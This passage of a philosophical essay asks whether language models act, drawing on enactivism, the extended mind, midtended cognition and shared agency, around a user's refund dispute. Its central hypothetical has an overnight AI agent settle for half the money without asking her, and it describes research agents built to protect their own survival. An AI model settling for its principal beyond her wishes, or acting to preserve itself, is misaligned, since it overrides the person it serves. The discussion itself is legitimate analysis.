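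They classify the model as an automaton, which runs without human intervention but doesn't define its own identity or norms. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" because it can hold a conversation and also stands between its users and the mass of human writing it learned from. Their description of it as a "library-that-talks" goes further than the library comparisons in the debate about cultural technologies, because people can also give the automaton a goal in ordinary language, and it can partly check whether the results match.

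People can imagine an argument with an absent friend and fill in the friend's side themselves. A chatbot's words come from outside the user, but Barandiaran and Almendros think the user still supplies the sense that somebody is there. They also describe "midtended" agency, a closer mixing of user and model in which the model helps to form the user's own intentions.

The idea of an imagined partner applies to Ana's second evening, when she talks with the chatbot. During the overnight run she isn't talking to anyone, so only the idea of an automaton that takes orders can explain what happens. Since an operation is not a decision, this account implies, as the tool view did, that nobody decided to settle at half.

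### Humans acting indirectly

A November 2026 essay in The Conversation avoids that result by treating whatever an AI agent does as indirect human action. On this view, someone always acted, though finding out who may take some work. In the case of the settlement, Ana is the obvious candidate, but the people who built and trained the system are also candidates.

But Ana can also act through her brother, and he acts too. The essay's thesis therefore needs a separate reason to think that a model differs from him in this respect, and the enactive conditions could provide one.

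It is also unclear how much indirect action can cover. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that people often cannot specify every step in advance, so they set an end goal and some constraints and leave the system to work out the means, including the smaller goals along the way. The paper calls this AI agency. A driverless taxi would be useless if its passenger had to specify every turn, and it must sometimes swerve to avoid a collision before it could consult anyone. The passenger wants to reach the station and the engineers want the car to be safe, but no human decides to swerve. The humans may still have swerved indirectly, in the sense that the swerve followed from what they wanted, but this connection is weaker than the one between Ana and a letter she has read and sent.

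Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) add that current systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid boundaries set by pre-programmed objectives. They don't rule out genuine agency in future systems. "Pre-programmed" describes a thermostat better than Ana's program, since no engineer wrote a rule about router refunds. Training gave the program general tendencies, and Ana supplied the goal in a sentence. Both still came from outside the program, so that part of the objection holds.

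### Choosing and sampling

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, something no bacterium could plausibly do. Such an agent takes its actions as its own, can answer for them and can recognise when it has fallen short. For example, someone who intends to keep a promise knows what would count as breaking it, and can later admit the failure or disown the promise.

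Keshet argues that agency requires intentional states that are meaningful for the agent itself. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a cold room is malfunctioning, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet argues that a language model's output is like the thermometer's reading, since the model processes relations between symbols without understanding what they stand for. He adds that models have no unified point of view from which they could endorse or disown what they produce.

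The title refers to the way a model's software picks each token. Suppose that, when the provider offers half, the network gives a probability of 0.7 to a reply beginning with "accept" and 0.3 to one beginning with "refuse". A random draw then decides between them. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the reply unpredictable without giving it an author, so the model has no room for choice just because the same prompt could have produced either answer. This seems right, since a coin doesn't become a decision-maker when a person flips it to decide.

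But this only defeats a poor argument for agency. Developers can switch off the randomness so that the program always picks the most probable token, and people would still disagree about whether it decided anything. If there is a decision, it is more likely to lie in how the network computed the 0.7.

A model that reasons may write out several solutions and select one, but Keshet says that it selects by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and never recognises a reason as a reason. He supports this partly by describing training as the prediction of human text, in which the model never works from its own output. That description leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The model therefore learns from more than patterns in what people have written, though this doesn't prove that it responds to reasons.

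Keshet's example of inconsistency also proves less than he suggests. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and, in another conversation, justify breaking one, without any capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, although someone can confront them with it later. A harness can partly do the same for a model by saving its earlier statements and returning them to it. Keshet could reply that the saved words still mean something only to people. His case would then depend on the claim that a model's internal states have no meaning of their own. To support that claim, he relies mainly on arguments by the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

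List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees that unpredictability is irrelevant, but asks only whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. Keshet considers this too weak, because treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it without making those beliefs meaningful for the system.

Keshet and the enactivists reach similar conclusions about language models for different reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent, but it surely doesn't regard its swimming as its own or hold itself to a promise. So agency could require self-maintenance without requiring commitments, or the reverse, and an argument for one requirement doesn't automatically support the other.

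### Where goals come from

Ana's goals also came partly from outside her. Evolution gave her hunger, her parents may have taught her to stand up for herself, and she needs money because she lives in a society that uses it. If getting its goals from outside disqualifies a model from being an agent, the same reasoning seems to disqualify Ana.

Barandiaran and colleagues anticipated something like this objection. They accept that social norms can start outside a person, and that an individual's identity depends on other agents and the environment to develop. But they require the individual to internalise the norms, act on them, succeed or fail, and be affected by the result. So Ana's upbringing poses no problem, because her dislike of being overcharged is now part of how she lives, whoever taught it to her.

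This answer lets Ana count as an agent, but then a model's goals can't be ruled out just because they came from outside. While the program writes to the provider, the developer's error measure isn't running. The program is acting only on tendencies that training left in the weights, and one could call these internalised too. The enactivist therefore has to rely on the last part of the requirement, that success or failure affects the one who acts. If the provider refuses to pay, Ana loses money and perhaps changes providers, but the weights stay the same. Some harnesses do use results to change later behaviour, so failure can have a lasting effect on the system. To meet the requirement, though, failure would also have to threaten or disrupt whatever keeps the system going.

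That is a demanding requirement even for people. Someone may leave money to strangers in her will and never learn whether it did any good. A firefighter who knowingly goes to her death to save a child is as clear a case of agency as any. An enactivist can say that these people act from identities they have spent their lives maintaining, and Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an act help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. But the firefighter's last act doesn't maintain her for long, and she does it for the child. It seems possible to pursue an end for its own sake, and not to keep oneself going. If a person can do that even once, the enactivist needs to explain why a system that has never maintained itself could not.

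Perhaps the firefighter could care about the child only because she was herself already a living being for whom things could go well or badly. Caring may have arisen that way in humans. The dispute is over whether it can arise any other way.

### Companies and mortal machines

Companies fit the enactive definition rather well, so they are not the simpler counterexample they seem to be, even though they set prices and sign contracts without having a metabolism. Sales pay the wages, the employees make the products, and the products bring in sales. If one of these processes stops for long, the others run down, and a company that expects this may close a factory to save itself. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that the enactive approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show that groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents. Barandiaran and colleagues left collective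 agency for later work, and there is a large separate literature on group agents.

But the example of companies raises a harder problem. Subscriptions to ChatGPT help pay for the computers that run it, so the model's answers help keep it running. An enactivist can reply that OpenAI manages this loop, and that the model is more like the kitten, which benefits from the warmth but doesn't provide it. That reply would not work for an AI agent that had to earn its own computing costs, tracked its balance and changed its behaviour when money ran low.

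Researchers have already built simpler systems with something to lose. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, start from the enactive account of language in *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024), which rejects the assumption that a language is a complete thing that data can capture. From this account they take three requirements and restate them in terms that engineers can check:

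- Embodiment requires a continuing body, which may be simulated, whose state limits what the system can do and which bears the consequences.
- Participation requires an exchange in which each side's words or signs change what the other does later.
- Precariousness requires that the system's ability to continue can fail, depending partly on its own actions, and that this risk guides what it does.

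A system has synthetic linguistic agency if it meets all three requirements within one continuing life. Chen and Chen find that an ordinary chatbot without memory meets none of them. A personal AI agent that stores notes about its user meets only the participation requirement, and the same is probably true of Ana's overnight program.

Chen and Chen name six existing systems that qualify. One is DECIDE-SIM, a simulation by Mohamadi and Yavari in which four language-model agents lose power every turn, negotiate over it, and shut down permanently if it reaches zero. Chen and Chen also built their own system, the Embodied Mortal Agent. It learns how different ways of speaking change a partner's willingness to protect it, and it chooses its words based on how the likely response would affect its remaining life. Its choice of words affected its survival when damage to its body persisted. When the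 experimenters reset the body each time, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected its survival.

These systems count against the view that no artefact could ever have something like a stake in what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues never claimed that, but they could still reject the examples. They insist that an agent's norms arise from its own organisation, and they warn against treating a system as an agent when it only satisfies constraints imposed from outside. An agent in a simulation like DECIDE-SIM stops at zero because a programmer wrote that rule, whereas a starving bacterium stops because the reactions that made it up have run down. Chen and Chen claim only that their system exhibits linguistic agency under their own operational definition.

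Suppose a developer gave Ana's overnight program a simulated body with a store of energy. Each message would use some energy, a successful refund would restore it, and if it ran out, the system would permanently erase the program's notes. The program might settle sooner to save energy, but it would read the same emails and bargain with the same provider. It is hard to believe that this addition would turn the program's operations into actions. An enactivist can conclude that the energy store only imitates a need. Someone who already thought the program was pursuing the refund can conclude instead that it never needed to keep itself alive to do that.

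## The view that the model becomes part of the user's mind

Even if a language model has no needs or goals of its own, it might be part of someone who does. Ana's memory has no needs or goals either, but it is part of her, and she uses it when she acts. If a model could become part of her in the same way, its work on her letter would be part of her own thinking.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about a third as long. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to check whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They ask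 why using the button shouldn't count as part of her thinking if using the implant does, since the only obvious difference is that the button is outside her head.

Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the thinking when it does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

The principle covers processes such as rotating a shape, but Clark and Chalmers also want to show that beliefs can lie outside the head. They compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed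 it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. He uses the notebook for almost everything, so the explanation of almost everything he does would have to include a belief about the notebook. They find that as pointless as explaining Inga's trip by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there instead. Any difference between the two men's beliefs about the museum must therefore lie outside their heads.

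The philosopher Brie Gertler, who criticises the argument, separates its claim about processes from its claim about beliefs and finds the one about beliefs more contentious. The claim about processes fits a chatbot drafting a letter, which resembles the Tetris button, while the claim about beliefs fits the chatbot's saved record of the date Ana returned her router, which resembles the notebook.

The parity principle seems to favour counting the drafting as part of Ana's thinking. If the words "the date shown on the enclosed receipt" had occurred to her, everyone would count that as part of her thinking. The same is true of the threat to complain to the regulator, since people have ideas that arrive complete and without effort. But Clark and Chalmers count a resource as part of a mind only if it is reliably coupled to the person, and for beliefs they look at four features of Otto's case.

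### Four conditions for belief

The four features are that Otto rarely acts on matters the notebook covers without consulting it, that he can easily get at the information in it, that he automatically endorses the information when he finds it, and that the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot's saved notes about Ana | A letter the chatbot has just written |
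|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly available and consulted | Yes | Only if she relies on the chatbot heavily | Only if she relies on the chatbot heavily |
| Easy to access | Yes | Yes, while the service works | Yes, while the service works |
| Endorsed automatically | Yes | Probably, for facts she supplied | Only if she is careless |
| Endorsed in the past | Yes | Yes, for facts she supplied | No |

Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their criteria for being part of someone's mind, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting of them. Someone who puts every question to the chatbot on her phone comes close to that description, but Ana, who uses one for the occasional letter, does not. Brief interruptions in access don't matter much, because Otto can't read his notebook in the shower and Inga can't consult her memory while she is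 asleep, but longer ones might. New Scientist reports that Clark worries that people who extend their minds into generative AI make themselves vulnerable if the services ever become unavailable.

Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition for a model to meet in the right way, because people ought to check what a language model produces, whereas Otto doesn't check his notebook against anything. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a model used well is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this implies that people could enlarge their minds by being careless. If Ana reads the chatbot's letter sceptically, the chatbot stays outside her mind, but if she signs whatever it produces, it comes closer to becoming part of her. A defender of the view could accept this, since people also trust their own memories more than they should.

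*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic endorsement. As *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains, an AI extender is so tightly coupled to a person's thinking that she would lose an enhanced ability without it. Examples include a system that labels her experiences so that she can find them again, and one that picks up what she failed to hear. But losing an ability is weak evidence of having lost part of one's mind, since a surgeon can lose the ability to operate when the electricity fails without losing any part of her mind.

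The new letter fails the condition of past endorsement because Ana could not have approved the threat to the provider before the chatbot produced it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether beliefs need past endorsement, because people may acquire some through subliminal perception. But without this condition, it is harder to exclude the strangers' phone numbers in Rupert's objection.

So the saved notes are better candidates for Ana's beliefs than anything the chatbot generates, although people use chatbots mainly for what they generate. The drafting could still be part of her thinking, because the four conditions concern beliefs, and people don't have to endorse a train of thought before having it.

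### Where a model differs from a notebook

A notebook only stores what somebody writes in it, while a language model can also bring ideas together and weigh them. Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, argue that comparing models to earlier tools works for looking things up and following procedures, but misleads when a model combines and weighs ideas. They worry that students will skip that work. Under the parity principle, however, this difference makes a model a stronger candidate than a notebook for being part of the user's mind, because combining and weighing ideas is plainly thinking when a person does it in her head.

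A model is also less stable than Otto's notebook, which normally changes only when he changes it. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and Ana may then get a different letter from the same request. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had slipped into his notebook, but leave the question open. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) consider someone who tears out the page with the museum's address just after Otto says he wants to go there. They argue that if the notebook is part of his mind, this could violate his right to mental integrity, just as interfering with Inga's brain to rearrange her memories would violate hers.

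*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. The paper argues that when a system is part of how someone thinks, users experience limits on the system as limits on the conditions of their thinking, and that such limits can infringe their "cognitive liberty". By this reasoning, a company that withdrew a popular model could be interfering with many minds at once. Some people will accept that, but others will say that the users have lost a service and will see the example as a reason to doubt that the model was ever part of their minds.

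It may also matter who owns the model. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) takes up Haraldsen's idea of "economic agency". Older aids such as writing and memory techniques generally served the purposes of the people who used them, but companies design many digital systems to serve interests that differ from their users'. This alone doesn't prevent a model from being part of a user's mind. Advertising also gives people ideas that serve the advertisers, and those ideas are still part of those people's minds.

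Clark still thinks the idea applies. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he holds that AI systems can in principle be parts of extended minds, and he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", practices that help ensure that delegating thinking improves people's own thinking rather than degrading it.

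Hygiene of this kind involves being critical, but it is compatible with automatic endorsement if most of the criticism comes first. Otto can trust his notebook without checking it because he was careful about what he wrote there. Ana could likewise learn which requests a model handles well and then rely on it for those, but she would have to start again whenever the company changed the model.

### Does coupling ever make two things one?

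Noller goes further and rejects the idea that a person is self-contained before she starts using a model. He describes language models as a relational process that helps to constitute human agency. He calls the relation between person and model an "extension relation", in which the model is more than something she uses but isn't another subject. Ana's second evening could have gone that way if she had asked for a polite letter, read the threat, discovered that she was angry enough to make it, and asked for a firmer tone. Her purpose would then have changed along with the text. Noller describes purposes and intentions as spread across people and machines, though he denies that this makes the machines autonomous.

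A customer's purposes can shift in the same way while she talks to a shop assistant, but the two don't share a mind as a result. Adams and Aizawa raised this objection with their example of a pencil. Noller's description of mutual influence doesn't answer it, even if it is accurate.

Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, argue that the objection misunderstands nonlinear interactions. They support this with a simulation of two very simple agents, produced by artificial evolution, that interact through sound. In a nonlinear system, the effect of each part depends on what the other parts are doing, so one can't work out each part's contribution separately and add them up. This is a good reason to study the pair as a whole, but a weaker reason to call it a single mind, because two people dancing also respond to each other in this way.

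Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, offers something more precise, a test called mutual manipulability. As Gillett and colleagues (2022) explain, once the skull no longer marks the edge of the mind, there is a danger of "cognitive bloat", in which everything that affects someone's thinking becomes part of it. The test is meant to separate the real components from the background. It asks for an effect in each direction:

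- Intervening on the component changes the whole activity.
- Intervening on the whole activity changes the component.

Otto's notebook passes the test because altering the address in it sends him to the wrong street, and giving him a new address to remember changes what the notebook contains. Switching off the lamp he reads by also stops him from finding the address, but giving him a new address to remember doesn't change the lamp, so the lamp fails the test.

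*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes an experiment to test whether the person and the model influence each other. The experimenter would change the model's memory, context or training and look for changes in the person's reasoning, then change the person's goals or prompts and look for changes in the model's outputs and internal workings. The proposal also requires a high degree of integration, measured along eight dimensions.

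### Testing the sentence completer and the overnight agent

In the sentence completer case, the activity is Ana writing her complaint. If the experimenter swaps in a model that suggests "3 March" instead of "the date shown on the enclosed receipt", Ana's sentence will probably change. If the experimenter gets Ana to write more angrily, or to write to her mother instead, the network receives different text and computes different suggestions. Only the running computation passes the test, because it both affects Ana's writing and is affected by it. The stored weights affect what she writes but stay the same whatever she writes, which makes them more like Otto's lamp.

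Whether the overnight agent passes depends on the activity chosen. If the activity is Ana's own thinking between midnight and morning, the program fails, because she is asleep and replacing its model would make no difference to her thinking. If the activity is settling the dispute, the program passes, because a model that conceded less readily might have refused half the money, and an instruction such as "get all 80 euros or nothing" would have changed what the network computed.

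But the provider's complaints desk also passes the test, and nobody would conclude that it is part of Ana's mind. The desk's replies and the negotiation would each change if the other were different.

Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, argues that the test alone cannot settle whether cognition extends beyond the brain. At the complaints desk, the test can identify the parts of an activity, but somebody must first decide that the activity is Ana's thinking. Adams and Aizawa can accept every result of the experiment and still say that writing a complaint is an activity that extends beyond Ana's head, but that all the thinking involved takes place inside it.

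The test works better for ruling things out, especially if timing counts. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* treats mutual manipulability as a case of continuous reciprocal causation, in which each side keeps affecting the other. Tesink and colleagues describe a similar condition from the philosopher Palermos, which would exclude a camera that someone uses to take a single picture. The sentence completer fits this condition well because Ana and the program affect each other every few words. The chatbot fits it less well because she writes a request, waits, and reads a finished answer. The overnight program exchanges text with the provider for hours but takes input from Ana only once, when she types her instruction, so her use of it resembles the use of the camera.

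*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) gives a stricter version that also requires the influence to be personal. A search engine changes how people look for information, but in much the same way for everyone. To count as part of Ana's thinking, a system must have learned enough about her that changes to its state affect her differently from other users. Researchers could test this by altering the system at random and comparing the effects on Ana and on others. An autocomplete tool that offers everyone the same phrases would fail, while a chatbot with a year of notes about Ana might pass. But personal fit probably can't make a cause of someone's thinking part of it. Glasses made to Ana's prescription affect her differently from anyone else without becoming part of her thinking.

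### When the tool proposes the next thought

The sentence completer does well on the test, but unlike Otto's notebook, it shows Ana words she never stored. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that such cases need a concept of their own. They start with a conversation at a conference, in which someone says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence, which expresses an opinion he already held. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect AI to supply such words increasingly often.

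The early literature on extended minds relied on examples of memory, in which it helps if the tool stays as it is, and assumed that the person is the only source of anything new. On that assumption, the less someone notices a tool, the more closely it belongs to her, because it is responding only to her intentions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give the counterexample of a smart tennis racket that anticipates a player's movements and adjusts them as she makes them. She may not notice the racket even though it is changing what she does. They also compare writing with pottery. A pot's shape emerges as the potter's hands work with the clay, so she isn't simply imposing a finished design. With generative AI, they write, the clay is starting to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements.

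Barandiaran and Almendros call the resulting process "midtended", a word they introduced for something between intended and extended. Midtended cognition takes place when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional creation of a product, such as a letter, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the product.

For the model to become part of the user's mind, two loops have to interlock. In one, the person writes, looks at what she has written and continues or revises. In the other, the model's output returns to it as input. The loops interlock only if the person adopts the model's contributions as part of what she is doing and her own loop remains intentional, so running both at the same time isn't enough.

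Ana's grey words show how a contribution can alter an intention. She meant to say when she had returned the router. By accepting "the date shown on the enclosed receipt", she also committed to enclosing a receipt, which she now has to find. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the standard account of action has difficulty with such cases because it requires the belief and the desire to be in place before the action. A defender of that account could divide the episode into smaller actions, in which Ana wanted to finish her sentence, saw words that would do, and pressed a key. This explains why she accepted the suggestion, but it explains little about how she came to plan on sending a receipt.

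Advice can also change someone's plans, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo distinguish it from midtended cognition by the size of the pieces exchanged. They call this scale "depth". Conversation is at the shallow end, where people exchange whole products or complete units such as paragraphs. Midtended cognition involves smaller pieces, such as single words or notes, which enter while the larger unit is still taking shape. Direct connections to the brain would be deeper still, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo are glad these remain mostly out of reach. A second scale, "width", measures how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read and written.

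When the chatbot gives Ana a finished letter with a threat in it, she can consider the threat before deciding whether to make it, much as she would if her brother had suggested it in conversation. When the grey words appear in the middle of her sentence, she may accept them before she has settled what she wants to say. So the system that suggests those words, the simplest of the three, is the most closely involved in her thinking. The overnight program does the most but is the least involved, because she isn't composing anything while it works.

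Midtended cognition doesn't require AI. The colleague who said "abstruse" is one example, and jazz musicians who improvise together are another, because they shape one another's playing in similarly fine detail. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo don't treat the model as another musician. They think the user is the only true agent in the exchange.

The authorship part of the definition is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. People adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo observe that they also do so out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work would be worse. They imagine a diner who hesitates over the wine. Her AI glasses suggest a white that suits her taste and her fish, and she orders it. Other wines on the list might have suited her equally well, but this wine's producer had paid for promotion. They fear an "intention economy",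 in which companies sell access to people as they make up their minds.

The same thing could happen to Ana. If her internet provider paid the email company to make complaints milder, she might type "I would like", see "to accept a credit" in grey, and press the key to accept it. She would feel that she had written the sentence. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that feeling like the author of something does not guarantee that it is authentically one's own. Their concept describes how a model can contribute to forming an intention, but leaves open how far that intention is the user's.

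It also doesn't answer Adams and Aizawa, because the definition assumes that the model's contributions can be part of the user's thinking and not only a cause of it. They could say that the grey words caused Ana to have a thought, which she then had by herself. But that description is complete only if we can say where the model's contribution stops and Ana's thinking starts, which is easier with a letter than with half a sentence.

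### From extended thinking to extended agency

If the completer really is part of Ana's thinking, Clark and Chalmers's conclusion about Otto indicates that Ana wrote the complaint. They write that Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system, made up of an organism and its external resources, and they recommend seeing "agents themselves as spread into the world". When Otto goes to the museum, his notebook is part of him and not a second agent, just as Inga's memory is part of her when she goes.

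In the same way, if the grey words are part of Ana's thinking, then Ana wrote the complaint. Her mind includes more than the tool view recognises, but she is still one person and the only author. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains why this must be the result. Theories of the extended mind ask when a resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, so they keep the individual as their unit, unlike theories of distributed cognition, which study how groups of people and tools do cognitive work together.

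The extended view and the tool view therefore disagree about whether the model is part of Ana, but they mostly agree that she is the one who acts. The disagreement matters for questions such as whether tampering with her software is tampering with her. But the extended view does not give the model a share in her actions. Noller comes closest to giving it one, since he wants responsibility to concern the human and the AI system together, but even he locates that responsibility in their pattern of interaction and never in the machine.

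The extended view doesn't show that the model lacks agency of its own, either. Clark and Chalmers think another person could in principle be part of someone's mind, and suggest that a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a client's beliefs. They quote a newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and whose wife, Nell, recognised people for him in hotel lobbies. If Nell Wooden was part of her husband's memory, she was also an agent who could have decided not to go with him. So a model could in principle be both part of Ana's mind and an agent, but a separate argument would be needed to show that it is an agent.

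Being part of someone's mind is also not enough to make a process's results her actions. The nervous climber's belief and desire were entirely in his own head, yet he let go unintentionally. Even if the overnight program were part of Ana, we would need a further argument to show that she accepted half the money.

The model probably isn't part of Ana's mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss a chatbot that answers questions using passages from Clark's writings, and ask whose mind, if any, the passages extend. Smart gives weight to who starts the process and who feels its effects, though not all of his co-authors agree. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go somewhere, and what he reads there guides him. In Ana's case, the harness makes the calls and receives the results overnight. *The Extracted Mind* seems to describe her case better. On its account, advanced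 tools can draw mental processes and skills out of a person instead of extending her mind.

Someone who counts the overnight program as part of Ana could say that this larger Ana was awake. Part of her slept while another part read the provider's emails and steered the negotiation. On this description, Ana guided what happened and accepted the offer. But the woman who wakes up has never heard of the offer and may be furious about it. The defender has to tell her that she settled the dispute herself, even if she complains that something settled it without asking her.

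## The view that person and model act jointly or form a new agent

Ana might more readily accept that she and the program settled the dispute together. That could mean three things. They may have acted jointly, as two people do when they carry a sofa downstairs, in which case there were only two agents. They may have formed a new agent, as employees form a company, with its own aims and judgments. Or agency may be spread over a network that also includes the workers who rated the model's answers and the firm that runs it, rather than belonging to any single person, program or company. These claims need different evidence, because two people can carry a sofa together without forming a new agent, and a company can act through employees who don't care about its aims.

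### Walking together

People can act side by side without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* takes an example from John Searle, in which people scattered around a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers could make the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers would be acting together. Searle thinks the difference lies in what the people intend.

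The most influential account of such intentions comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside. All three keep pace and avoid bumping into one another, but only the friends are walking together. He thinks the following conditions are enough for that:

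1. Each friend intends that the two of them walk.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, and not by dragging the other along.
3. Each intends their detailed plans to fit together. Two people don't share an intention to go to New York if one means to drive and the other means to trick her onto the train.
4. Each is willing to give the other at least a little help if needed.
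5. Each keeps the intention only while the other does.
6. Each responds to what the other intends and does, in ways that keep the walk going.
7. All of this is out in the open between them.

The chatbot seems to meet some of these conditions when Ana writes her letter. If she asks for a firmer tone, it produces a firmer draft, and she adjusts her next request in response. It is less clear whether the chatbot has the required intentions. For Bratman, someone who intends an end looks for means to it, rules out options that conflict with it and doesn't reconsider it without a reason. A chatbot's output can follow this pattern throughout a conversation. For example, if Ana mentions that she wants to stay with the provider, the next draft may drop a threat to cancel. But people who doubt that models have intentions will say that the text only looks as if something intended the letter.

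In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby distinguish choosing good means to a fixed end from choosing and reconsidering the ends themselves. Machines may be good enough at the first for people to leave the means entirely to them, but Strasser and Wilby think machines cannot do the second, because a designer or user always supplies the end. They compare this with two cooks making hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint, and deny that the cooks are truly collaborating. Bratman, however, finds it plausible that a coerced person can sometimes take part in a shared activity. The coerced cook didn't choose to make the sauce, but he may well intend that the two of them make it, since his life depends on it. So a chatbot that got its end from Ana could still act with her, if it really had that end.

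Failing Bratman's conditions would not rule out joint action either, because he offers them as sufficient and allows that there may be other ways to share an intention. He also sets aside activities in which one participant has authority over another, such as a school trip led by a teacher, and Ana has authority over the chatbot. Still, any account of joint action needs at least two agents, and Ana's impression of acting with another agent cannot show that there were two. Searle points out that someone can intend "we are pushing the car" when the supposed helper is only stretching his calves against it, or when nobody else is there.

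The overnight settlement is harder to see as joint action because Ana and the program had nothing like an agreed plan. She wanted her money back, and if she would have refused half, accepting it conflicted with her plans. People can act jointly even while one of them is asleep. Two sailors crossing an ocean take turns sleeping, but they still sail the boat together because they have agreed on a course and either would wake the other if it had to change. The settlement would have been more like joint action if Ana had told the program to wake her before accepting less than 80 euros.

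### Junior partners

Small children don't meet Bratman's conditions very well. *Pacherie's Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention* quotes the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who doubts that all joint action requires such sophisticated thoughts about other people's minds, since young children appear to act jointly without them. In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow develops an account of the social abilities of small children and some animals that don't make plans.

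In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) ask whether a similar relaxation could apply to machines. They suggest that some exchanges with language models are neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction, and that future models might be junior participants in "asymmetric joint actions". In these actions, one side has many more of the relevant abilities than the other, as when a parent and a toddler bake a cake together.

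Strasser's later talk, *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (2024), explains what the junior partner would need. It must have a minimal form of agency and coordinate with the human by anticipating what the human will do and exchanging social information. Coordination also takes a minimal sense of commitment, meaning expectations about the partner or a motivation to do one's part. But Strasser allows that in the most minimal case only the human has this sense of commitment. The exchange is quasi-social because the human draws on social skills and the machine has features that make the human's reactions appropriate in a more than metaphorical sense.

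This describes Ana's side of the second evening well. Her exchange with the model is unlike using a calculator, because she explains her situation, says "please" and gets annoyed when a draft misses the point, and the model responds to her annoyance in the next draft.

However, the proposal may count too many things as participants. The sentence completer also anticipates what Ana will do next, and few people would call it even a junior participant in her complaint. Whether it qualifies depends largely on what counts as minimal agency. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, deny that a hammer or a wind-up toy is an agent, but they accept an electric toy car programmed to steer in certain ways in certain circumstances, because it controls part of the situation and can fail to follow its rules. They say that a person and a machine cooperate when they share a goal that the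 person has defined and the person has not anticipated everything the machine might do. Ana and the overnight program would meet that description. But a machine can share a goal in this sense simply because a person gave it one, so sharing a goal is little evidence that the program decided anything. Schmidt and Loidolt reserve "social partnership" for participants who are generally on a par.

AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, holds that the ability to converse is enough to make a chatbot a social agent. Franda and Sansò (2025), in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, think that even "quasi-social" is too strong a term for artificial systems. Children and animals lack an adult's reasoning skills, but they have emotions that help them connect with others. Artificial systems lack this capacity, so Franda and Sansò explore the view that these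 systems are non-social agents, which can act with purpose but cannot enter into social relations.

The comparison with children also fails on commitment. A toddler who helps bake a cake wants there to be a cake, and will protest if someone else takes the spoon. If only Ana is committed to the letter, she and the model don't share a commitment.

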